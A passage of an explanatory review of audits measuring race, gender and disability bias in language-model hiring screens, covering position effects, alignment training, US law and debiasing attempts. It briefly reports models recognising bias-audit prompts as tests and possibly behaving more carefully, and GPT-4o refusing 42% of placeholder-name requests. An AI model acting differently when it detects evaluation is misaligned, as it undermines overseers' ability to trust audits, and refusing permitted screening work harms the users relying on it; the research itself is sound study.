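The gap depends only on these split pairs, because two acceptances add one to each side and two rejections add nothing to either. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to both profiles in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396 it accepted the white name alone 953 times and the Black name alone 443 times, so

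race gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The statistical test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses the same two counts. If race made no difference, the split pairs should fall evenly between the two sides, like tosses of a coin. With b and c as the two counts, the test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above about 3.8 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. GPT-3.5 scores 186 and GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.6.

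GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the thirteen later models measurably favoured Black names, although two of these results, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, and the other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap.

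Most of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of profiles, giving an impact ratio of about 0.98 for Black names, well above the four-fifths mark of 0.8. Only one result in the table falls below that mark. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of profiles, and its impact ratio for men was about 0.79.

Many decisions can change with the name even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5, but its changes favoured the two sides almost equally. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer in only 2.3% of pairs, but those changes clearly favoured Black names. An employer who cares about treating each applicant equally might prefer Gemma, while one who cares about group averages might prefer GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the changes may be random, because models' answers can vary slightly even on the setting that Gao and colleagues used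 to make them repeatable. The researchers do not report how often a model changed its answer to an identical profile.

The claim of a reversal between generations also rests on a single model from 2023. Date alone does not explain the later results, since Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest advantage for Black names and its Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model released four months later, had almost none. OpenAI's models went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, which is consistent with overcorrection followed by balance, but the last two are small, cheap models and may not represent the company's best. The results are also less certain because GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, a difference Gao and colleagues do not explain.

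They also report that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and suggest alignment training as a common cause. The table only weakly supports this. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5. Llama-3.1-8B had a large race gap and only a small gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku had the opposite pattern.

### Choosing between two CVs

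Models behave differently when they compare two candidates than when they screen profiles one at a time. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Language models had also written the CVs and job descriptions, which covered 70 occupations. Each model received every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so an unbiased model would pick the woman half the time.

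Over 30,690 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 picked women more often than chance would explain. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the figure rose to 58.9%. The preference was stronger in occupations where more women work (a correlation of 0.48), so stereotypes about who does which job probably played some part. They cannot be the whole cause, because women were picked more often in all 70 occupations, though the difference for carpenters was small enough to be chance.

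The order of the CVs had a larger effect than the names. The models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models favoured it. Each woman was listed first in one version of a pair and second in the other, so the two averages imply that a woman listed first won about 70% of the time and a man listed first about 57%.

Rozado then replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models picked A 52.3% of the time, so even a neutral label gave a slight advantage. When each label stood for men and women equally often, the models picked men and women at equal rates. This confirms that the names had caused the preference. It is weaker evidence that hiding names would work on real applications, because Rozado had told the models that wrote the CVs to leave out gender cues. Real applications contain such cues. Wilson and Caliskan cite research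 in which women more often used words like "volunteered" and men more often used words like "repaired".

Rozado also had the models rate each CV alone, from 1 to 10. Women's ratings were higher by a negligible amount, and no single model had a reliable gap. When the same models had to choose between the same CVs, they picked women 56.9% of the time and men 43.1%. Men's selection rate was therefore 0.76 of women's, which fails the four-fifths rule. A slight preference that changes a rating by only a fraction of a point is enough to decide a forced choice between two nearly equal candidates.

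### Black men and the limits of averages

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a reversal for women but not for Black men. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random from real distributions and assigned names at random, so the groups had equal qualifications on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower.

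Among women, Black names scored 0.16 points above white names, and among men they scored 0.30 points below. These differences average to 0.07 points against Black applicants, so an audit that compared names only by race would have missed most of the disparity and could easily have concluded that there was no bias.

Differences of a fraction of a point matter when an employer applies a cutoff. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that one Black man in sixteen lost five points and the rest lost nothing. About 35% of all applicants scored 80 or higher. With a cutoff of 80, An and colleagues estimate that Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men with similar qualifications, white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely.

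The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and summarised the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models, including GPT-3.5, gave women higher scores. Most also gave Black men lower scores than white men, so at least two of the 2024 models must have done so. Gao and colleagues found that Black names did as well as white names or better in the same period. However, they used names of both sexes and reported race and gender separately, so their race gaps could be averages of opposite effects for men and women.

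Women's scores gained more in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the penalty for Black men was larger. An and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have responded to each state's politics, but with only five states this is little more than a guess.

### How a candidate's position affects the choice

Several studies, including Rozado's, have found that the order of CVs affects which candidate a model chooses. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) compared six orders of the same candidates and found that the choices of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed markedly. GPT-4's choices were more extreme. In many cases it chose a particular candidate almost always or almost never, even with prompts designed to produce an even split.

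Whether a model favors the first candidate listed can depend on how good the candidates are. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on invented résumés at four levels of quality. The models tended to pick the first candidate when the candidates were strong and a later one when they were weak. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, only résumés at the highest level gained from coming first, while with Llama 3 8B those at the top two levels did.

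When choosing between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. Nearly all the candidates who won from the other position were women. Yin and colleagues had selected résumés for which the choice changed with the order, so the 92.8% is not typical of ordinary screening. It applies to close calls, which is also where shortlist cutoffs tend to fall.

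Yin and colleagues show that a position effect can hide a model's real preference. This does more harm than merely breaking ties between equal candidates. Suppose a model values candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. If the model always gives its most likely answer, A wins when listed first, by 5.2 to 5.1, and B wins when listed first, by 5.3 to 5. The two candidates look equal, although the model rates B higher.

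Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value reveals the difference. A then wins 62.5% of the time from first place, and B wins 87.5% of the time. Yin and colleagues applied this idea to real models by raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied, and asking the same question many times. In one case where the order had seemed to decide everything, the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. So when an auditor or employer asks in both orders and records a changed answer as a tie, the candidate who is better by the model's own standard may lose a deserved advantage.

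Yin and colleagues also found preferences for individual names within a single group. In a test using only names common among white Americans, Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. Such preferences may explain some of the pairs in which Gao and colleagues saw an answer change without any overall preference by race. They could also mislead audits that use few names per group, because the effect of one favored or disfavored name could look like an effect of race.

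The order of candidates also affects newer models, which do not always favour the first. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models in November 2026: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They made pairs of résumés in which one was clearly stronger, by removing required qualifications or adding useful ones. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues take this to mean that the weaker candidate usually won when listed second, but the models could also declare a tie, so the weaker candidate may not have won most of the time. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

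### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. The embedding models that favoured white names began as copies of a model trained only to predict text, and their developers then tuned them mainly to match texts with queries. Chat models are also trained to answer people, which may have changed which names they favour. The embedding test also made names compete for the top 10% of a list, while Gao and colleagues asked about one profile at a time.

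Differences in method can reverse a result even when the model is nominally the same. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, but favoured women by 0.45 points on a scale of 100 when An and colleagues asked for scores. The résumés and instructions differed, and the versions may have too, because OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times. An and colleagues got similar results when they added a full job posting, so their brief job descriptions are probably not the main reason for the difference, although other tests with richer prompts have given different results. The model's date alone cannot explain the supposed change from favouring men to favouring women.

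*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether bias in hiring, lending and emergency medicine depends on how the question is asked. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the same profiles and asked for three kinds of judgement: a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four candidates.

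The pattern did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The hiring scores favored Black names by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, the same direction Gao and colleagues found for most recent models, but this difference was also not significant after the correction.

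These findings are compatible with small gaps in individual models. Both audits tested Qwen3.5, which Gao and colleagues found favoured Black names by 1.04 points. A gap of that size in one model out of five would move the average by only about 0.2 points, and the yes-or-no test could reliably detect only average gaps of about 0.5 points or more. The test also used only 12 basic profiles for each field, and few of them may have been close enough to the cutoff between yes and no for a name to change the decision.

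The studies differ more in how they treat ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one profile under names from four racial groups, the models ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks may be the right answer for identical texts, so this part of the test could not measure any preference. The researchers chose not to run a version that ruled out ties, arguing that a forced order among identical candidates would reflect only their positions. Rozado's experiment suggests that this is not always true, because the models there could not declare a tie and still favoured women even when positions were balanced. However, those models were older, and the two CVs in each pair had different contents.

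Models may also recognise an audit and behave more carefully. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier prompt and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of the prompts with four identical profiles as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of those with profiles of varied quality and none of those with a single profile. Recognition therefore probably does not explain the results of Gao and colleagues, who showed one profile at a time, although the two studies tested mostly different models. It is a serious concern for any audit that puts identical résumés side by side.

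To get a ranking that did not look like a test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed strong and weak profiles and had each racial group appear equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest difference between demographic groups, but the uncertainty is too large to say for certain that position mattered more. The position effect was at least comparable to the demographic difference, and far smaller than the order effects Rozado found when models chose between two CVs.

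One of the researchers' own checks shows how easily an audit can produce a false finding of bias. When they reworded the question, Black names seemed to lower scores by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, because those names had been assigned, on average, to weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points. This kind of mistake is much harder to detect in a real applicant pool, where nobody can assign names to résumés.

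The most recent evidence, from Roy and colleagues, again differs by model. They put 400 first names, associated with five ethnic groups and both sexes, on the same résumés and compared the scores. Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores had 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models' scores had none. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with names typical of Hispanic men and 85 with names typical of South Asian women.

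They also tested Indian surnames associated with different castes and found no significant difference on average, but individual scores could differ sharply. After they removed two required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Both names had scored 85 with the full résumé. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so such differences can cancel out in an average.

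None of these audits covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. Results for earlier models are a poor substitute because the gaps have varied so much, even between models from the same developer.

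## How alignment training changes hiring choices

In most tests, chat models released since 2024 have treated candidates with Black-sounding or female names the same as those with white-sounding or male names, or slightly better. One suspected cause is alignment, the further training that teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and social norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) by comparing models before and after alignment. Alignment increased the models' preference for women and Black candidates and their penalty for disabled candidates. It also taught the models to take qualifications into account, which makes the result harder to interpret.

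### Choosing between candidates with stated traits

The study covered 20 aligned models and 9 base models. The aligned ones included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Ten of the open models had a public base version, which made ten before-and-after pairs.

The researchers generated 100 candidates for each of 177 US occupations, which together cover nearly half of the country's employment. They drew education, experience, grades and skills at random, mostly from public labour-market data, and GPT-4o turned these details into résumé text. Every résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. A block near the top stated these traits, so the models did not have to guess them from a name, although few real résumés state a candidate's race. Each model compared 400 pairs of different candidates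 per occupation, 70,800 in all, and answered "1" or "2".

Because the researchers assigned the traits independently of the qualifications, they could estimate how much each trait by itself changed the choice between candidates A and B. For the aligned models, the result was

ln(chance of A / chance of B) = 0.119 × woman + 0.079 × Black − 0.066 × disabled + differences in qualifications and position

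Each trait counts as 1 if only A has it, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. The three numbers are log discrimination ratios. A log discrimination ratio is the natural logarithm of one group's selection rate divided by the other's, with everything else equal. To convert it to a percentage, raise e to that power and subtract 1:

e^0.119 − 1 = 0.126, or about 13%

The aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (53% against 47% in a choice between two people). They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones (52% against 48%) and disabled candidates 6% less often than others (48% against 52%). The effects add up, so a Black woman had an advantage of 0.198, or 22%, over an equally qualified white man. Black men also did better than white men, unlike in An and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5.

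These effects are modest. In Rozado's experiment, models picked women about 32% more often than men. Wang, Shen and Thaler compare the advantage for women to an extra year of education, but the models gave education little weight. A year of work experience counted for more than four times as much, so being a woman helped a candidate less than three months of experience did. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Two alternative analyses put the advantage for women at 8% and 15%, and the disability penalty at 5% and 10%.

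Every aligned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates, while others penalised them. The disability penalty ranged from about 4% in the occupations with the fewest disabled workers to 9% in those with the most. The advantage for women was larger in better-paid occupations.

### What alignment added

The table shows the weight of each trait and qualification in the ten before-and-after pairs. The weights for grades and general skills are per standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

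| Trait or qualification | Base models | Aligned models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 4.3 times |
| Higher grades | +0.142 | +0.496 | 3.5 times |
| Technology skills | +0.088 | +0.295 | 3.4 times |
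| Higher general skills | +0.074 | +0.304 | 4.1 times |

Alignment increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. But it also multiplied the weight of every qualification by three to five. The base models chose almost at random, so all their weights were close to zero, and these weights grew as the models became more decisive.

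Alignment training increased the weight of race and gender relative to qualifications by only about 10% to 50%, and it reduced the relative weight of disability. A disability hurt a candidate's chances as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education in the base models, but only as much as having 0.9 fewer years in the aligned ones. As the title claims, alignment "amplifies" the effect of these traits on a candidate's chance of being picked, but it amplifies their weight relative to merit much less. Base models are not a fairer alternative for employers, because they barely distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

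The paired comparison is good evidence that training after the base stage caused the change, since the two models in each pair share an architecture and most of their training. It does not show which part of that later training was responsible. Teaching the model to follow instructions, rewarding answers that people prefer and adding safety examples could each have contributed.

### How credentials and missing information affect the choice

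Wang, Shen and Thaler found two patterns behind the averages that economists have also found in human employers. The more important one is that aligned models give some groups more credit for the same credentials. A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds that an aligned model would choose a white man without a disability. It added 0.32 for an otherwise similar woman, and nearly the same for a Black man or a disabled white man. Women and Black candidates also got slightly more credit for each year of experience, while disabled candidates got slightly less.

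An employer might reason this way if they assume that people from disadvantaged groups had to overcome more to earn the same credentials. The models' choices fit that reasoning, but the experiment did not test whether they were based on this assumption.

The other pattern is a larger penalty when information is missing. Résumés for candidates with no work experience left out the work section and the skill descriptions it would have contained. This hurt everyone, but women and disabled candidates slightly more. The advantage for women shrank from 15% to 10%, and the disability penalty grew from 7% to 11%. The paper also describes an extra penalty for Black candidates, but its estimate for the aligned models is small enough to be due to chance. Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination, which means filling a gap in what is known about a person with an assumption about their group.

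For a candidate with average qualifications, the extra credit that alignment gave for credentials mattered more than the penalty it added for missing information. The extra credit added 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates, while the penalty subtracted only 0.011 to 0.015 for each group. The credit for disabled candidates is uncertain. General skills and grades should add nothing to it because they are measured as distances from the average, and none of the other changes in credit for this group is statistically distinguishable from zero.

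### Why disability might differ

To explain why alignment did not help disabled candidates, Wang, Shen and Thaler examined Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. They used GPT-5.4 models to label 110,295 safety examples, about 5% of one of its alignment datasets. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, disability was 22% less common than gender and 33% less common than race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, the gaps were 34% and 40%.

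This is only a correlation, and it fits the results imperfectly. Race was more common than gender in examples about treatment, yet across the ten pairs alignment helped women more than it helped Black candidates. The study did not retrain Olmo with more material on disability, which would have tested the explanation directly. Olmo-3-7B also had the largest disability effect of any model in the study, so the Olmo family may not be typical.

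The researchers also examined the layers of Olmo-3-32B. They took pairs of white men without disabilities, changed one label on the first man's résumé, and measured how far each layer then leaned towards choosing him. In the last layer, alignment shifted this lean by +0.267 for the label "female", +0.440 for "Black" and −0.083 for "disabled". Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive but still the smallest of the three. The order of the shifts was similar in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen 2.5-72B.

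These measurements show where in the model a label starts to affect the choice, but not why. The last layer's lean is close to being the answer itself, so it is unsurprising that it matches the model's behaviour. To show that an internal feature caused the penalty, the researchers would have had to alter it and see whether the choices changed.

Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that the law and public debate may also have played a part. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covered race and sex, but disabled workers did not get comparable protection until the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The 1990 law also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, whereas norms about race and sex mostly call for ignoring the trait. A model that has learned to ignore race might still treat disability as relevant to the job.

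Models can also treat disabled candidates badly in ways that comparing two résumés would not reveal. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung et al., 2025) checked 2,820 hiring scenarios generated by six models for problems such as tokenism and portraying disabled people as inspirational or superhuman. The scenarios varied the candidates' disability, gender, nationality and caste. Some of these problems, including tokenism, increased sharply when a disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

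### Newer models with no measured gap

All the models in the hiring experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and some later models may not favor candidates by race or gender. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial or gender gap in the yes-or-no audit by Gao and colleagues, and Vohra and Ravikiran found none across five recent models.

Those results may not carry over to a choice between two people. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gender gap in the yes-or-no audit, but it favoured women when it had to choose between two candidates of stated gender. The models Rozado tested showed the same contrast, so GPT-5.4-mini might also show a preference in a head-to-head test. GPT-5.4-mini's clean result also doesn't cover disability, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

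### The comparison with human employers

Wang, Shen and Thaler compared the models with human employers, using a combined analysis of 169 experiments with made-up applications, run in several countries between 2005 and 2020. Employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than white candidates, disabled candidates 41% fewer than non-disabled candidates, and women 4% more than men. Averaged across the individual aligned models, the corresponding figures were 9% more for Black candidates, 6% fewer for disabled candidates and 13% more for women.

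The two sets of figures measure different things. An employer can call back both applicants or neither, but each model had to pick exactly one. Employers also usually had to infer race from a name, while the models saw it stated explicitly. The size of the human penalty depends heavily on which experiment is used for comparison. In Kline and colleagues' experiment at large US companies, applicants with Black-sounding names heard back only 8% less often, a penalty about as large as the models' preference in the opposite direction.

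The disability comparison is weaker still. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a review by economists at Ghent University, warns that the 41% may be too high. Job adverts can leave out requirements that a particular disability would make hard to meet, so some rejections may have been legitimate. The applications also named specific conditions, such as blindness, autism or past depression, while the models were told only that the candidate had a disability. A US experiment cited by Wang, Shen and Thaler found a smaller penalty of 26%.

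Averages for women also obscure differences between jobs and over time. According to the Ghent review, employers have tended to favour men for jobs mostly done by men and women for jobs mostly done by women. Overall, women faced a penalty before 2009 but have since had a slight advantage.

### A correction or a new form of discrimination

People who see the models' preferences as an improvement can compare the models with the recruiters they would replace. If those recruiters turn away many qualified Black and disabled applicants, a model with a much smaller bias gives these applicants a better chance. They can also make the more ambitious argument that the preference itself is justified. If discrimination makes credentials harder to earn, an applicant who faced greater barriers may be more able than another with the same résumé. Giving that applicant more credit could then make the ranking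 more accurate and partly remedy unfairness elsewhere. Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the models' inferences are accurate.

But the preference is poorly targeted as a remedy for discrimination. Women get the largest boost, although employers already slightly favour them on average, while the models add to the penalty that disabled candidates already face from people. A model also cannot determine whether a particular applicant has suffered discrimination.

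The opposing argument is that employers owe fairness to each applicant. A man who loses a place because his rival is listed as female is no better off when another employer unfairly favours a different man. Gao and colleagues take this position, writing that a screener that systematically favours either side fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. But ignoring group membership leaves in place any past unfairness that has shaped the résumés, and rejecting every imperfect model may leave the decision with a more biased person. Neither argument justifies the disability penalty.

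US law is closer to the equal-treatment view. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, forbids employers to reject "any individual" because of race or sex. The Supreme Court emphasised those two words in a 2025 opinion, reproduced by the law firm Rieders Travis, in the case of a heterosexual woman who said she had lost a promotion because of her sexual orientation (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, 2025). The court ruled 9–0 that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, 2025). A white man who sues over a biased ranker therefore faces the same standard as a Black woman.

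Two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, still allow certain voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Under the federal guidelines, such a plan had to address discrimination or an imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, and it had to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew those guidelines in June 2026 on the grounds that Title VII gives every individual the same protections (EEOC, 2026). Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). A preference that a model picked up in training would probably not have qualified anyway, since nobody designed it to fix a particular imbalance and it has no end date.

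Hidden preferences are also hard to challenge. An employer that does not know its software gives weight to race may lack the intent that a disparate-treatment claim usually requires. Rejected applicants could claim disparate impact instead, but the federal government is trying to limit such claims. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the commission's current reading of the disparate-impact rules is unconstitutional. The department says the opinion requires applicants to prove that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and to identify a fairer alternative that works equally well for the employer.

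The opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still sue. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the commission, defends the existing rules as one of the few ways to hold automated hiring systems accountable. She also points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) that the rules protect qualified workers of all backgrounds. Narrowing them could therefore also make it harder for white or male applicants to challenge a model with a hidden preference for other applicants.

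## Realistic job details and attempts to remove the bias

An employer that suspects its ranking model is biased can start by telling it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions kept racial gaps small when the prompt contained little more than a résumé. When they added details that a real employer would supply, the same instructions failed, and one model advanced Black candidates about 12 percentage points more often than white ones. They then removed most of the gap by changing the model's internal calculations.

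### Telling the model not to discriminate

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés of IT workers, dropped nine very long ones in most tests, and gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and answer "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the candidate. It also included one of four instructions against bias: a brief reminder of the law, a stern warning against favouring any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about equal opportunity.

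The realistic version added a company name and text about the company's culture from the careers page of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some prompts also said that more than 200 people had applied, that the company could interview only ten, and that the model should accept only about the top 10%.

The table shows the average gaps across the four instructions, in percentage points. As before, a negative gap means an advantage for Black or female candidates.

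| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta details | Gender gap, simple prompt | Gender gap, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −6.6 | −3.8 | −6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −1.1 | −8.9 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −8.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
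| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.3 | −6.8 |

With Meta's details and the legal reminder, Mistral accepted 29.7% of white candidates and 44.1% of Black candidates. That is an impact ratio of 0.67, the same as Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers, but in the opposite direction. Meta's page contained phrases about diversity that might have encouraged the preference for Black candidates. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about as large.

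Karvonen and Marks emphasise that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably. But stricter standards may explain much of the pattern. With the simple prompts, the models accepted between 75% and 95% of candidates on average, which left few decisions close enough for a name to matter. Adding Meta's details cut Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40%, while Gemma-2, which had the smallest racial gap, still accepted 80%.

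Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer made the models more lenient again. Gemini's racial gap almost disappeared. Karvonen and Marks report no measurable bias in this condition, but their figures still show GPT-4o favouring Black candidates by about 4 points. Adding the top-10% rule brought Gemini's gap back to about 7 points. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of white candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates, so Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview even though the gap was only about 6 points.

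Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested a more direct instruction in Japanese, which told models to ignore the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

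Women's scores were 0.16 points higher than men's without the instruction and 0.14 points higher with it, a change small enough to be due to chance. The next table shows each model's average gap divided by the standard deviation of the individual gaps, which makes it easier to compare models that use the scoring scale differently. Positive numbers favour women.

| Model | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
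|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 0.34, also continued to favour women after the instruction. The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, since its margin of error allows for a reduction of about two-fifths in the overall gap. Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried only one wording, on résumés that described American careers. But *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two other prompts on ChatGPT, one asking it to explain its reasoning and the other adding a statement encouraging diversity, and neither consistently reduced the gender gap.

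### Removing names and other clues

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used software to replace each name with a placeholder, which removed almost the entire advantage for women. This was nearly certain in advance because the male and female versions differed only in the name. As with Rozado's neutral labels, the result may not hold for real résumés, which contain other clues to gender. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it.

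A college can signal a candidate's race, as a name can. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to suggest that a candidate was Black, and Georgetown and Emory, mostly white colleges in the same cities, to suggest that a candidate was white. With details about Meta in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points, and the other two open models favoured them by 2 to 3 points. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race might not explain the whole gap.

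In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied subtler clues to ethnicity and gender in Singapore. They made 100 anonymous résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. The 18 models they tested could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while activities and hobbies mostly revealed gender.

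The models generally ranked Chinese men highest and Malay and Indian women lowest. Karvonen and Marks instead found a preference for women and Black candidates, so a correction designed for American names could miss the bias in Singapore. When the models compared each résumé with a version without personal details, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points. The groups ranked in a similar order across different kinds of occupation, although some hobbies may be relevant to particular jobs, as a robotics club could be for an engineer. Chinese candidates still did best in a test of four models where only the stated language differed.

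A model that can infer a candidate's background does not necessarily use it when scoring them. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models 620 Australian résumés that listed only English under languages. From the rest of the text, the models identified the ethnic group each résumé was meant to suggest 76% of the time. Yet scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed on average by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

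Chen and Xiao also show how an audit can create an apparent bias. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one comparison gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths mark. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. However, every résumé met the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted everyone, so this test was unlikely to detect a bias that affects only borderline candidates.

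AI writing tools can add clues about a candidate's gender to a résumé. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, asked language models to write German résumés from identical profiles under male and female names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still reliably tell which résumés the models had written for women, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. It was much less successful at telling résumés written under German names from those written under Turkish names. A jobseeker who uses such a tool could therefore reveal their gender even to an employer that hides names.

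### Explanations that leave out race and gender

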